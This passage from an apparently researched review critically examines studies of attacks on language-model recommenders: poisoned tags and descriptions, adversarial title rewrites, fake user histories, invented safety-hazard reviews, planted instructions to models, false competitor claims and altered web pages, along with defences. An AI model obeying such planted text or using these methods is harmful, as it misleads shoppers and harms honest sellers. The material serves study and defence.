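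The small dataset adds to the uncertainty. GroupLens describes it as "not an appropriate dataset for shared research results" because it is a development version that may change. All 610 users had rated at least 20 films, so the upper limit of 100 ratings removed the 245 most active users and 83% of the ratings. Nazary and colleagues don't state where they drew the line between the classes, but a long-tail film in the remaining catalogue may well have only one or two ratings. The GroupLens page *MovieLens Latest Datasets* also lists a much larger collection, with about 2 million tag uses on 86,000 films. It would give far better estimates of which tags are typical of popular films.

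### Whole classes, not one film

The method as described alters the tags of popular and long-tail films as whole classes, not those of a few chosen targets. Nazary and colleagues don't report how many films they altered. If they changed five tags on half of the 3,079 films, they made about 7,700 edits. A moderator would almost certainly notice that many, since the dataset's 610 users wrote only half as many tags between 1996 and 2018.

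This design also makes the results hard to apply to a seller. When every long-tail film gets more attractive tags at once, the films compete for the same places, and any one of them may gain almost nothing. A studio that altered the tags of a single obscure film would not face that competition, so the failure of mass promotion doesn't show that the studio would fail. The attacker also promoted and demoted films in the same run, so it is unclear which edits caused which changes. Popular films may have dropped because of their own new tags or because mid-tail films, which kept theirs, now matched the profiles better. Separate runs for promotion and demotion, each with a handful of target films, would solve both problems.

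No independent team appears to have replicated or criticised the tag experiment by October 2026. The same group has published two follow-ups, both of which rewrite item descriptions instead of tags. The earlier one, *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2025), summarises the tag study as showing that modified tags "can bias item ranking", but does not mention that promotion failed. The later one, *A Resource for Studying Textual Poisoning Attacks against Embedding-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025), tracks the average rank of the attacked films themselves and how often they reach the top of the list, measurements that the tag study lacks.

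## Can a language model's small rewrites of item descriptions move rankings?

In the May 2025 follow-up to the tag attack, Nazary and colleagues had a language model rewrite the descriptions of selected films to promote long-tail films or demote popular ones. They conclude that small rewrites can do both, but their results support promotion for only one of the two embedding models they tested and give almost no support for demotion.

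### A budget of 10%

The attacker looks for rewrites that change the films' exposure as much as possible within two limits:

$$\max_{\{\tilde D_i\}}\sum_i \Delta\,\text{Exposure}(i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(D_i,\tilde D_i)\le\delta\,|D_i|,\quad \text{Sim}(D_i,\tilde D_i)\ge\sigma_{\min}$$

$D_i$ is the original description of film $i$ and $\tilde D_i$ is the rewrite. $H$ counts the changed tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\delta$ is 10%, so up to six tokens may change in a 60-token description. $\text{Sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two versions, which must be at least about 0.80.

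The similarity limit allows large changes to a record. The invented record with 40% borrowed text, which gained one user and lost another, still had a similarity of 0.83 to the original, so it would pass.

Nazary and colleagues compared three kinds of rewrite. The emotional rewrite adds words such as "exhilarating" to promote a film or "lackluster" to demote one. In the borrowing rewrite, the language model adds phrases from the descriptions of five films in the opposite popularity class to the target film's description. The combined rewrite does both in one pass.

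If the published examples are typical, the rewrites in this study were not small. The 10% limit was an instruction to the language model, and the examples exceed it. The sample description has 11 words, so the limit allows about one change, but the emotional version has 25 words and the borrowing version adds a 16-word sentence about a different film.

### Recounting the May 2025 results

The recommender retrieves 50 films using embeddings from either OpenAI or Sentence Transformers, an open-source family of embedding models. An OpenAI language model then ranks the films into a list of 20 based on a user profile. The profile is either a filled-in template or a summary written by a language model.

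The table gives the average rank of the rewritten films, where 1 is the top of the list. Cells are in bold where a rewrite moved the films in the direction the attacker wanted.

| | OpenAI, no attack | Emotional | Borrowing | Combined | Sentence Transformers, no attack | Emotional | Borrowing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, retrieval | 31.53 | **28.65** | **28.54** | **25.16** | 21.01 | 33.00 | 29.23 | 32.16 |
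| Promotion, final list, written profile | 7.00 | 8.25 | **6.67** | **4.67** | 5.27 | 8.00 | 6.40 | 7.50 |
| Promotion, final list, template profile | 6.50 | **6.00** | **3.00** | **5.89** | 4.92 | 8.50 | 7.33 | **1.00** |
| Demotion, retrieval | 25.56 | 22.80 | 24.66 | 20.60 | 26.99 | 21.69 | 25.13 | 25.91 |
| Demotion, final list, written profile | 5.72 | 4.95 | **5.87** | 5.44 | 4.95 | 4.40 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
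| Demotion, final list, template profile | 5.65 | 5.53 | 5.63 | 5.38 | 4.96 | 4.57 | 4.67 | **5.00** |

With OpenAI embeddings, promotion improved the average rank in 8 of 9 cells. With Sentence Transformers, it did so in only 1 of 9, and long-tail films fell by 8 to 12 places at retrieval. Nazary and colleagues write that the Sentence Transformers pipeline "occasionally reverses the direction of movement", which understates a reversal in 8 of 9 cells. They suggest that generative reranking makes the OpenAI pipeline more sensitive to wording, but the gap between the two pipelines already appears at retrieval, before a language model reranks anything.

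Rewrites meant to demote popular films lowered them in 2 of 18 cells, by 0.15 and 0.04 places, and raised them in the other 16. Nazary and colleagues report that the combined rewrite produced the largest changes in demotion. It did at OpenAI retrieval, but there it raised the films about five places, from 25.56 to 20.60.

### What an average rank leaves out

The 1.00 in the Sentence Transformers columns is presumably an average over only the lists on which a rewritten film appears, since a film that misses the list has no rank. A single appearance, in first place, would be enough for that score, so it need not mean the attack was perfect.

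Suppose a film ranks third on one user's list and seventh on another's, so its average rank is 5. If a rewrite drops the film from the second list, the average improves to 3 although only half as many users see it. If the rewrite instead keeps the film's rank on both lists and adds it to a third user's list at rank 20, the average worsens to 10 although more users see it.

The averages also seem to rest on very few lists. All 16 final-list figures in the promotion half of the table match a fraction with a denominator of 12 or less, rounded to two decimals, and fewer than half of all two-decimal numbers do. In the paper's main example, a fall from 7.00 to 4.67, the second figure could come from a film appearing on three lists, at places that add up to 14.

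The unattacked recommender's results also varied between runs. With OpenAI embeddings and the template profile, its recall (the share of a user's known films that reach the list) was 0.0853 in the promotion runs and 0.0972 in the demotion runs. No description had changed and the retrieval figures were identical, so the 14% difference came from the language model's reranking.

### The July 2025 version

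Nazary and colleagues published a workshop paper in July 2025 that reports new runs on 120 users but doesn't correct the May table. It adds embeddings from Meta's LLaMA3 and a fourth type of rewrite, called a trigger, which inserts a fixed phrase word for word. The published example claims that the film won several Oscars.

The OpenAI promotion result did not recur. In the nine cells the two papers share, promotion improved the average rank eight times in May but only once in July, when three cells tied. The July paper cites a large improvement, from 5.00 to 2.33, and attributes it to Sentence Transformers, but the table lists it under OpenAI.

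The July paper also reports how often a rewritten film made the list, which shows how few cases the averages cover. Nearly all the promotion rates match whole-number counts out of 4,560, which would be 38 films times 120 users, and nearly all the demotion rates match counts out of 7,080, which would be 59 films times 120 users. The improvement from 5.00 to 2.33 compares an average over two appearances with an average over three.

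Converted in this way, the results for the final list with the template profile are:

| Appearances of rewritten films | No attack | Emotional | Borrowing | Combined | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, Sentence Transformers (of 4,560) | 17 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| Promotion, OpenAI | 6 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Promotion, LLaMA3 | 23 | 15 | 13 | 18 | 38 |
| Demotion, Sentence Transformers (of 7,080) | 96 | 120 | 82 | 111 | 112 |
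| Demotion, OpenAI | 55 | 92 | 94 | 48 | 81 |
| Demotion, LLaMA3 | 114 | 18 | 138 | 20 | 41 |

The LLaMA3 rows contain the strongest evidence in either paper. Emotional wording cut the popular films' appearances from 114 to 18, a fall of 84%, and the combined rewrite cut them almost as much. Results with the written profile were similar, with falls from 100 to 24 and 21. A rewritten description can therefore demote a popular film, at least in this system. But the system was a poor recommender even before the rewrites. Its recall at retrieval was 0.037, about half that of the other two, so an operator choosing among the three would probably not pick it.

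A promotion attack must get a film retrieved and then recommended, and with LLaMA3 three of the four rewrites achieved only the first. All four made the long-tail films appear more often near the top of the retriever's results, from 37 times before the attack to between 63 and 96 times. Only the trigger phrase also made them appear more often on the language model's final list, from 23 times to 38, and it got a film onto 0.8% of the possible lists. The other three rewrites made the films appear on the final list less often than before, though all four look successful when judged by average rank.

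The OpenAI rows are harder to trust. Retrieval recall was 0.078 without an attack and between 0.089 and 0.107 in all eight attacked runs. Rewriting the descriptions of a few dozen obscure films can't plausibly make recommendations that much better for everyone. The attacked and unattacked runs probably differed in some other way, perhaps in which 120 users were drawn. That could also explain why the popular films became more visible after rewrites meant to hide them.

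Nazary and colleagues also tested a larger edit budget with OpenAI embeddings only, raising it from 10% to 40% of tokens. With the larger budget, emotional and trigger rewrites pushed popular films further down the rankings, but only emotional rewrites clearly reduced how often those films made the list. When the goal was to promote long-tail films, the larger budget barely changed their average ranks, though combined and trigger rewrites got them onto more lists.

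### Attackers who can ask the recommender

The 2024 rewriting attacks targeted recommenders that read item text without searching a separate text store. In the most successful versions, the attacker received feedback from the recommender during the rewriting, which the MovieLens attacker did not.

Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, studied a seller who can edit only the descriptions of their own products. They fine-tuned a small language model on product descriptions, so that it wrote like a listing, and then fine-tuned it again with a penalty for low predicted scores:

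$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{promotion}}=\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\max\big(R^{u}_{\max}-\Theta(u,i)+\lambda_1,\;0\big)$$

$\Theta(u,i)$ is the recommender's predicted score for user $u$ and target product $i$, $R^{u}_{\max}$ is its highest predicted score for that user on any product, and $\lambda_1$ is a small margin. If a user's top score is 4.6, the target's is 3.9 and the margin is 0.1, the penalty is 0.8. The penalty reaches zero once the target beats the old top score by the margin, so training stops trying to raise the target's score for that user. A separate term keeps the text fluent. A seller with only black-box access to the recommender computes the penalty on a local imitation of it.

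Larger models such as Llama-2 take a lot of compute to fine-tune, so the researchers put a few of the small model's rewrites in the prompt as examples instead. They report that both versions significantly raised the target products' rankings across four recommenders and three datasets, and that the prompted version was slightly less effective but wrote more fluent text.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, edited titles instead of descriptions. Their comparison of methods on one model, RecFormer, shows how much the feedback matters. They took 10% of the products in three Amazon categories as targets and measured exposure as the share of users whose top 50 included a given target:

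| Change in exposure | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positive words added to the title | −14% | −15% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 rewrites the title to be more attractive | +4% | +27% | +25% |
| Typos, chosen by querying the recommender | +427% | +365% | +264% |
| Word substitutions, chosen by querying the recommender | +448% | +520% | +409% |

The query-based methods change a word, check whether the recommender's score for the product rises, and keep the changes that help. The word-substitution method needed about 84 to 104 queries per product and changed between three and four words. In the biggest gain, 520%, the share of users with a beauty product in their lists rose from 0.46% to 2.84%.

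Adding praise without feedback did not increase exposure on this model, despite the paper's statement that even the simplest insertion of words does. GPT-3.5's rewrites, the nearest equivalent to the emotional edits in the MovieLens study, produced modest gains.

Popular products gained more exposure than unpopular ones in all 12 comparisons, so the method would help an unknown seller less. Recommenders that the researchers had fine-tuned on the shop's own data were harder to attack. The altered titles helped on another recommender only if it used the same underlying language model. When the researchers moved titles tuned against TALLRec, which is built on LLaMA, to RecFormer, which isn't, exposure in the Sports category fell from 0.20% to 0.09%, so tuning a listing for the wrong model can reduce its exposure.

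The typos were also easy to undo. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 correct errors in the attacked Beauty titles, exposure under the typo attack fell from 2.13% to 0.59%, close to its original level. Exposure under the word-substitution attack fell only from 2.84% to 2.01%, because a plausible synonym doesn't look like an error.

### Adding fake histories

PUDA, the 2026 attack from *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, also imitates the target system, but with less access to it. The attacker sees 20% of users' interactions, can send a limited number of requests, and doesn't know the instructions that the recommender's language model receives. A language model generates candidate instructions from the visible data, then combines and mutates the best ones until they stop improving. The attacker uses the best result to train a small copy of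 the recommender, then finds products that the copy recommends unusually often. The attack bases the target product's new title on these products and popular ones.

The researchers reject a title if its similarity to the original falls below 0.90, which is stricter than the limit in the MovieLens study. Even so, their sample rewrite of an eyebrow pencil's title adds a durability claim and a size. They also use the copy to help write the histories of fake users, which mix the target with popular products.

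The tests promoted five of the least popular items in each of three datasets. For comparison, the researchers also tried four older text-editing methods of the kind that Zhang and colleagues used on titles, alone and together with random fake histories. These are the hit rates:

| HR@50, in percent | Beauty | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.032 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Text edits alone, range of four methods | 0.016–0.032 | 0.019–0.066 | 0.095–0.127 |
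| Text edits with random fake histories | 0.024–0.045 | 0.038–0.056 | 0.116–0.147 |
| PUDA | 0.093 | 0.066 | 0.164 |

On Beauty, the text edits alone did no better than no attack. Random fake histories improved the result in 10 of 12 comparisons, and PUDA's more careful histories and titles tripled the unattacked hit rate. On Goodreads, however, adding punctuation to titles did as well as the full PUDA attack. The comparison doesn't show how well PUDA's titles would do alone, because all the text-only rows use the older methods.

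Every rate in the table is below 0.2%. PUDA used fake accounts equal to 2% of the real users, or about 800 on Beauty. If the hit rate is computed over all 40,226 Beauty users, the fake accounts and new titles together put the target items in the recommendations of about 25 more people.

### Which claims sway the model

None of these experiments isolates what kind of wording persuades a language model that is already reading the record. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, which covers shopping, hiring and the review of academic papers. For each of 200 shopping requests, a model chose among five products, one that met every requirement and four that each missed exactly one, such as the preferred brand. The researchers then added a persuasive cue to one of the four inferior products and measured how often the model still picked the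 best one.

The authority cue attributed the product to an invented prestigious brand. The marketing cue announced a flash sale or said that only one was left, and the bandwagon cue claimed thousands of recent sales. The table shows the share of requests, in percent, for which each model chose the best product, before and after the cue:

| | Authority | Marketing | Bandwagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 86.5 → 76.5 | 86.5 → 84.0 | 86.5 → 62.5 |
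| Gemini-3-pro | 93.5 → 84.5 | 72.0 → 72.5 | 84.0 → 55.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 → 77.5 | 86.0 → 68.0 | 86.0 → 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5 → 84.0 | 89.5 → 90.0 | 89.5 → 71.0 |

Claimed sales caused the largest drop for every model, between 18.5 and 28.5 points. (The paper reports the Gemini-3-pro drop as 24.5, but its own figures give 28.5.) Sales pressure had a large effect only on GPT-4o. These results fit the SIREN run, where specific claims worked better than general promotion.

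Gemini-3-pro, the newest of the four models, lost the most accuracy to the sales claim, so newer models aren't necessarily safer here. It did resist cruder tricks, such as a planted command to buy the product, which cut Gemini-2.5-pro's accuracy from 86.5% to 40.5% but did not lower Gemini-3-pro's. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

The smaller differences in the table call for some caution. Gemini-3-pro's accuracy before any cue should be about the same in every test, but it ranges from 72.0% to 94.0% across the shopping tests. A nine-point drop is well within that 22-point spread, while a 28.5-point drop is not.

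Lost accuracy also overstates the seller's gain, because some shoppers end up with a third product. When the sales claim lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 19.5 points, the product that carried the claim gained 15.5. The products were also nearly equal by design. In the hiring version, a fake endorsement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.5 points when the weaker candidates missed one of three criteria, but not when they missed two. A false claim is therefore most useful in categories full of close substitutes, such as phone cases or kettles.

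Tang and colleagues then added a warning to GPT-4o's instructions, telling it to guard against such cues and judge the options on quality. The gain for the product with the sales claim fell from 15.5 points to 6.5. A shop knows its own sales figures, so instead of relying on the model to discount sales claims, it could remove them from descriptions and give the model the real numbers.

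## How do fake reviews steer a recommender that reads them?

Recommenders use reviews because they contain information that no catalogue field does, which also makes invented reviews hard to refute. A shop can replace a seller's claim about sales with its own figures, but it has no record to check when a customer writes that the brakes failed on a tour company's jeep.

Sellers can normally edit only their own records, but reviewers can post on the pages of businesses they don't own. One review can accuse a company and name the competitor to use instead. In older attacks, fake users' ratings and reviews were mainly training data for the recommender. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) automates that approach with language models. In the attacks below, the recommender's language model reads the review when it answers.

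Most review text seems to have little influence. *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that language models predicting ratings on four datasets did worse with reviews alone than with ratings alone, and that having both didn't reliably help. Star ratings matter more. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) estimates that one full rating step is worth roughly ten times as much to a hotel as first place in the list of options, which is worth about $12 a night. But these results concern ordinary reviews, and an attacker can write one that reports an injury, which might have more influence.

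### A page with a quarter of its reviews planted

Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, tested fake reviews in ten kinds of travel service, from scuba diving centres to boutique wineries. For each service, they gave the model a page of listings and reviews, a few thousand tokens long, and one of 50 requests phrased as a traveller might write them. The attacker wanted the model to recommend LocalGems, a company the researchers invented and used in all ten services. They planted a quarter of the reviews on each page and counted the attack as a success if the model named LocalGems as its main or only recommendation.

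Every planted review introduced its writer, made a claim about the providers, presented LocalGems as better on that point and recommended it. Only the claim varied. Some reviews reported a safety hazard at a competitor, such as a lapsed certification, and blamed it on the competitor's choices. Others described an official body's endorsement of LocalGems or compared specific qualities such as price and the guide's expertise. None contained an instruction to the model.

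For comparison, the researchers also planted explicit instructions, accusations of unethical conduct that involved no danger, and plain praise for LocalGems:

| Planted text | LocalGems recommended | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Invented safety hazard | 60.4% | probably 4 |
| Instructions to the model | 66.0% | 4 |
| Misconduct complaint | 8.2% | 4 |
| Plain praise | 6.8% | 3 |
| Nothing | 0.7% | 3 |

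The 60.4% appears to come from the same four models as the two rows below it, since the average for hazards across all six models in the study is 66.0%. The difference between the misconduct complaint and plain praise is small enough to be due to chance.

All six models read the hazard, endorsement and comparison reviews:

| LocalGems recommended, in percent | Hazard | Endorsement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
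| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5 | 90.7 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7 | 78.9 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 74.9 | 76.3 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 75.3 | 85.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7 | 68.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5 | 4.0 | 9.3 |

The rows for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama are almost identical, which is surprising because the models differ so much in size. One of the rows may be a mistake.

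Zendel and colleagues attribute the effect to the safety framing, since an accusation without a hazard had so little effect. But the comparison reviews contained no hazard either, and they averaged 69.2% across the six models. Hazards were the most effective claim only on Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model. On the others, a specific reason to prefer LocalGems to a competitor seems to have been enough. A complaint about ethics may not count as such a reason when the traveller only asked for a good guide.

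A quarter of a page's reviews is a lot for an attacker to control. In a separate test on one service and two models, the researchers enlarged the jeep-tour page to 120 reviews and varied the number of planted ones. Four planted hazard reviews, 3.3% of the page, succeeded 74% of the time, and 32 succeeded 78% of the time. The success rate on Gemini was close to its maximum throughout, so the evidence on the effect of adding more reviews comes mostly from Grok 4.3. Its rate was 52% with four reviews, 40% with 16 and 64% with 32, but with only 25 requests per model at each level, much of that variation could be noise.

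The position of the hazard reviews on the page mattered more for some models than for others. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended LocalGems 22.8% of the time when the reviews were at the top and 13.0% when they were in the middle. Fake upvotes changed the success of the hazard reviews by at most 3.4 points.

These results come from one set of reviews, which the researchers wrote from their own templates with help from language models. LocalGems also had no history, whereas a real company trying the same thing might already have bad reviews for the model to read.

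### Dropping the competitors

A model can reach the attacker's choice by comparing all the providers and ranking the target first, or by rejecting competitors until the target is the obvious one left. Years of good reviews can outweigh one bad report in a comparison, but they may have no effect when the model is eliminating providers. In one published answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected a history guide company because several recent reviews described safety failures, despite describing the older reviews as overwhelmingly positive, and suggested LocalGems instead.

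In successful hazard attacks, four of the six models eliminated a competitor 97% to 99% of the time, and the other two did so 70% to 75% of the time. The share was at most 64% for endorsements and at most 28% for comparison reviews.

Part of that gap comes from how Zendel and colleagues measured it. They had a language model label the answers and told it to count a competitor as eliminated only if the recommender rejected it because of a hazard, such as an accident or a missing licence. A review that mentions no hazard can rarely lead to that label. The labels were also uncertain. A person who relabelled 100 answers agreed with the model in 90% of cases on whether the attack had succeeded, but agreed much less on the reasoning behind each choice (a kappa of 0.479, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

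An attacker can hurt a competitor more easily than win a recommendation. In a test on three services and three models, the recommender eliminated a legitimate provider in 90.9% of answers but recommended LocalGems in 68.4%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 90.0% and 52.7%, so more than a third of its answers eliminated a competitor without recommending LocalGems.

### Claims the model can't check

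A seller can try something similar by writing about a competitor in their own product description. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this on coding assistants choosing which of two software packages to install. The attacker's description falsely stated that the other package was no longer maintained. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose the attacker's package in all 72 test cases, although the registry's data favoured the other package. Across 13 other models, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates from zero to nearly 100% depending on the model.

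The attack mostly failed when the model had to choose the product with the better displayed star rating. False claims that disputed the meaning of the rating changed 4 of 59 choices, and claims about a product's condition or origin changed 2. Louck and colleagues then ran the same recommender on another team's shopping scenarios, in which a seller falsely claimed that a cheaper competing product had been discontinued. That claim changed 39 of 75 choices. A listing displays its rating but usually has no field for whether the product is discontinued.

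Visible evidence doesn't always protect the model. When Louck and colleagues told it to choose by the date of the latest release and an official deprecation flag, both visible to it, the false claim still succeeded in 45 of 72 cases. But the travel requests were close to the worst case, because they asked for a good or reliable provider without specifying how to judge one, and a listing wouldn't show the hazards. The model would probably be harder to mislead if a traveller asked for the cheapest licensed taxi and the page showed prices and licence numbers.

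Louck and colleagues also tried presenting each description as a statement by its publisher. The attack still succeeded in all 72 cases, because the model named the publisher as the source of the claim but relied on it anyway. Adding a warning that nobody had verified such statements reduced the successes to 51. Their preferred defence is to delete sentences in which a publisher makes claims about somebody else's product. With this defence, one of 131 attacks on two models still worked.

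That rule doesn't carry over to reviews, since a review is supposed to be about somebody else's product. A platform could limit each review to the business it is posted under and delete the line that sends readers to LocalGems, which might stop the promotion but would leave the invented hazard in place. Processing each review in a separate model call, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose, would also let the invented hazard through, because a call can legitimately report that the business under review is "unsafe".

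### Search, filters and browsers

In the main experiment, the model always received the planted reviews. Zendel and colleagues also tested taxi drivers and jeep tours with a retriever that had to find them. Each service had nine or ten review pages, two of which contained some planted reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered from the pages that the retriever chose. One retriever was BM25, a standard method that scores pages by the words they share with the request, and the other compared embeddings. The last column gives the chance that a retriever choosing pages at random would fetch at least one poisoned page:

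| Retriever and pages fetched | Poisoned page fetched | Success once fetched | Success overall | Fetched at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, 1 page | 59% | 61.8% | 30% | 21% |
| BM25, 3 pages | 89% | 66.0% | 57% | 56% |
| BM25, 5 pages | 98% | 51.4% | 50% | 81% |
| Embeddings, 1 page | 1% | – | 1% | 21% |
| Embeddings, 3 pages | 5% | 20.0% | 1% | 56% |
| Embeddings, 5 pages | 70% | 49.0% | 31% | 81% |

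The overall rate isn't exactly the product of the two rates before it, because all three are averages over the two services. The table still shows how much the retrieval condition matters. The same model recommended LocalGems 98% of the time when given the single consolidated page directly.

The embedding retriever fetched poisoned pages less often than random choice would. The two poisoned pages must have been poor matches for these requests, and two other pages might have given the opposite result. Genuine reviewers wrote most of the text on those pages, so the attacker had little control over how well they matched. With at most ten pages to search, fetching five means reading at least half the collection. The range from 1% to 57% therefore shows that the choice of retriever can decide the outcome, but it is weak evidence about platforms with thousands of pages.

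An operator can also screen retrieved text for planted instructions. Zendel and colleagues tested two such filters on their reviews, an open classifier from ProtectAI and the commercial service Lakera Guard. ProtectAI's classifier passed every hazard review and 54% of the planted instructions. Lakera Guard passed 78% of the hazard reviews and 16% of the instructions, but it also blocked 8% of the genuine reviews. The researchers estimated each attack's success rate behind a filter by multiplying its pass rate by its success rate without one. For Lakera Guard, this gave 47.1% for hazards and 10.6% for instructions.

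This calculation treats the attack as a single text that either gets through or doesn't. A page with a quarter of its reviews planted contains many such texts, and the jeep-tour test suggests that losing a fifth of them would hardly matter. Some of the instructions would probably get through too. Both estimates may therefore be too low, and the advantage of hazards over instructions may be slightly smaller than the 1.7 to 4.4 times the researchers report.

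The researchers then put a poisoned page of fictitious operators online and asked four commercial browser assistants for a recommendation, 20 times per attack:

| LocalGems chosen | Hazard reviews | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |

The Codex difference, four trials against none, could be chance. The researchers compared only the two attacks, without a clean page or plain praise as a baseline, so some of these choices may not be due to the hazard. Still, a browser assistant reads whatever page the user has open, so the attacker doesn't have to get past a retriever.

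### Attacks that only demote

In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) found that planting an instruction to recommend a product can demote it. The test used 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds, including blog reviews, expert reviews and product pages. Four were about a model made by Edifier, a lesser-known brand, and Paeng hid an instruction to recommend it in one of them. On Claude Opus 4.6, the share of trials in which the Edifier earbuds made the top two fell from 54% to 8%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 26% to 8%. When Paeng removed the document instead of altering it, the rate on Opus was 28%. The planted instruction therefore lowered the rate more than removing the document did, which suggests that the model also discounted the three unaltered Edifier documents.

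A competitor could try to make a model recommend a product less often by posting a review that praises it and clumsily orders the model to recommend it. Paeng raises this only as a possibility. The test skipped retrieval, and the effect varied by model and brand. The same instruction raised the product's recommendation rate on GPT-4o-mini from 17% to 40%, so an attacker who guessed the wrong model would help the product they meant to harm. With a stronger combination of planted text, Opus recommended Apple's earbuds in 42% of trials instead of 76%, while a drop for Samsung's from 34% to 20% could be due to chance.

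Asking the model to look out for manipulation didn't help. When Paeng required a verdict on each document, Opus identified the instruction in every trial and wrote in 96% of trials that it would judge the products on their merits, but it recommended the Edifier earbuds in 4%. Giving it criteria such as battery life and price brought the rate back up to 36%.

A shopping agent that can both read and post reviews creates another route for attack. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on websites, includes a task in which the user asks the agent to review a product based on what recent customers say. One of those customer reviews is a planted safety alert, which claims that the batch is contaminated and that bots wrote the positive reviews, and tells automated assistants to repeat the warning. The attack succeeds if the agent posts a low-rated review that repeats the false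 claim. No other product gains directly, but the seller gets a second bad review, this one from a real customer's account.

### Requiring corroboration

Zendel and colleagues propose adding a few lines to the recommender's instructions as a defence. The model must treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources make it, or if the accounts that make it closely resemble each other in wording, timing or structure. The model may mention an unverified claim, but it can't reject a provider on safety grounds until independent sources support the claim.

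They tested this on jeep tours, taxi drivers and historical tours, with 150 answers from each model:

| | LocalGems recommended, before → after | A competitor eliminated, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 64.7% → 0.7% | 83.3% → 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% → 1.3% | 90.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88.0% → 8.7% | 99.3% → 11.3% |
| All three | 68.4% → 3.6% | 90.9% → 4.0% |

The models still cited the hazard in 98.4% of answers, so they had read the planted reviews but did not act on them. Attack success collapsed when the researchers blocked elimination, which is better evidence for the role of that step than the labels are. Unlike Paeng's warnings, the rule specifies what the model must not do with a suspicious claim.

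The attacker in this test didn't adapt to the rule, however. The planted reviews came from shared templates and all told a similar story about the same few providers, which is the kind of similarity the model was instructed to look for. An attacker who knew the rule could spread the claim across more accounts and sites and vary the wording. Language models make that easy, and *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can tell reviews written by these models from real ones.

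The rule also applies to honest warnings. The first guest to report a leaking gas heater in a tent is a single uncorroborated source, so the assistant would still weigh the campsite on its merits. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but didn't measure it. They suggest that platforms could supply evidence the page lacks, such as account histories and networks of reviewers. Those records would help with batches of new accounts, but less with the customer whose shopping agent had copied a false alert into a review. That customer's account is genuine and has no link to the attacker, so the review would look like independent corroboration.

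## What happens when the recommender retrieves from the open web?

A platform can refuse a listing, suspend a seller or delete a review. But when a recommender answers from a web search, its knowledge base is whatever pages the search returns that day, and no catalogue owner has checked them.

Marketers now write web pages to get AI assistants to cite or recommend them, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Much of it is ordinary promotion, such as publishing clear and accurate specifications. The attacks in this section also use web pages to influence assistants, but they promote products that don't exist or don't suit the person asking.

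Researchers showed in 2024 that web text could steer search chatbots towards a chosen product. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the early attacks. Kumar and Lakkaraju added text to a product's page in an invented catalogue and optimised it using the model's internals. Pfrommer and colleagues placed instructions at the top of a page and refined them using only the model's answers. Nestaas and colleagues wrote their text by hand and tested it with dummy websites. Of the five academic studies compared, only theirs queried live answer engines. These attacks relied on commands or machine-optimised text, which a filter can look for. The 2026 experiments mostly use pages that read like ordinary web writing.

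### Invented brands in real search results

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested whether models will recommend a nonexistent brand because web pages mention it. Their benchmark, FORGE, covers 225 products and services in 15 categories, from screen protectors to restaurants in Shenzhen. For each one, they ran a live web search in Chinese and saved the first ten usable pages. On each of the top three, they replaced the most prominent brand with the invented one. They left the rest of each page unchanged, including its address and its place in the results. Twelve models then made recommendations from the ten saved pages, and the attack counted as successful if the invented brand appeared in a model's answer.

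The fooled rate ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral 3, a small open model, and averaged 42.7%. No model named an invented brand in 275 answers based on the unaltered pages. The models ranked the invented brand first in 57% of the successful attacks. Larger models weren't reliably safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 40.4%, three times that of Gemini 3 Flash.

The paper's title refers to a smaller test on six open models and 45 digital products, in which Luo and Chen also tried altering just one page. These are the fooled rates:

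| | One page, ranked first | One page, ranked second | Top three pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11% | 2% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 2% | 36% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27% | 4% | 58% |
| Ministral 3 | 27% | 2% | 64% |

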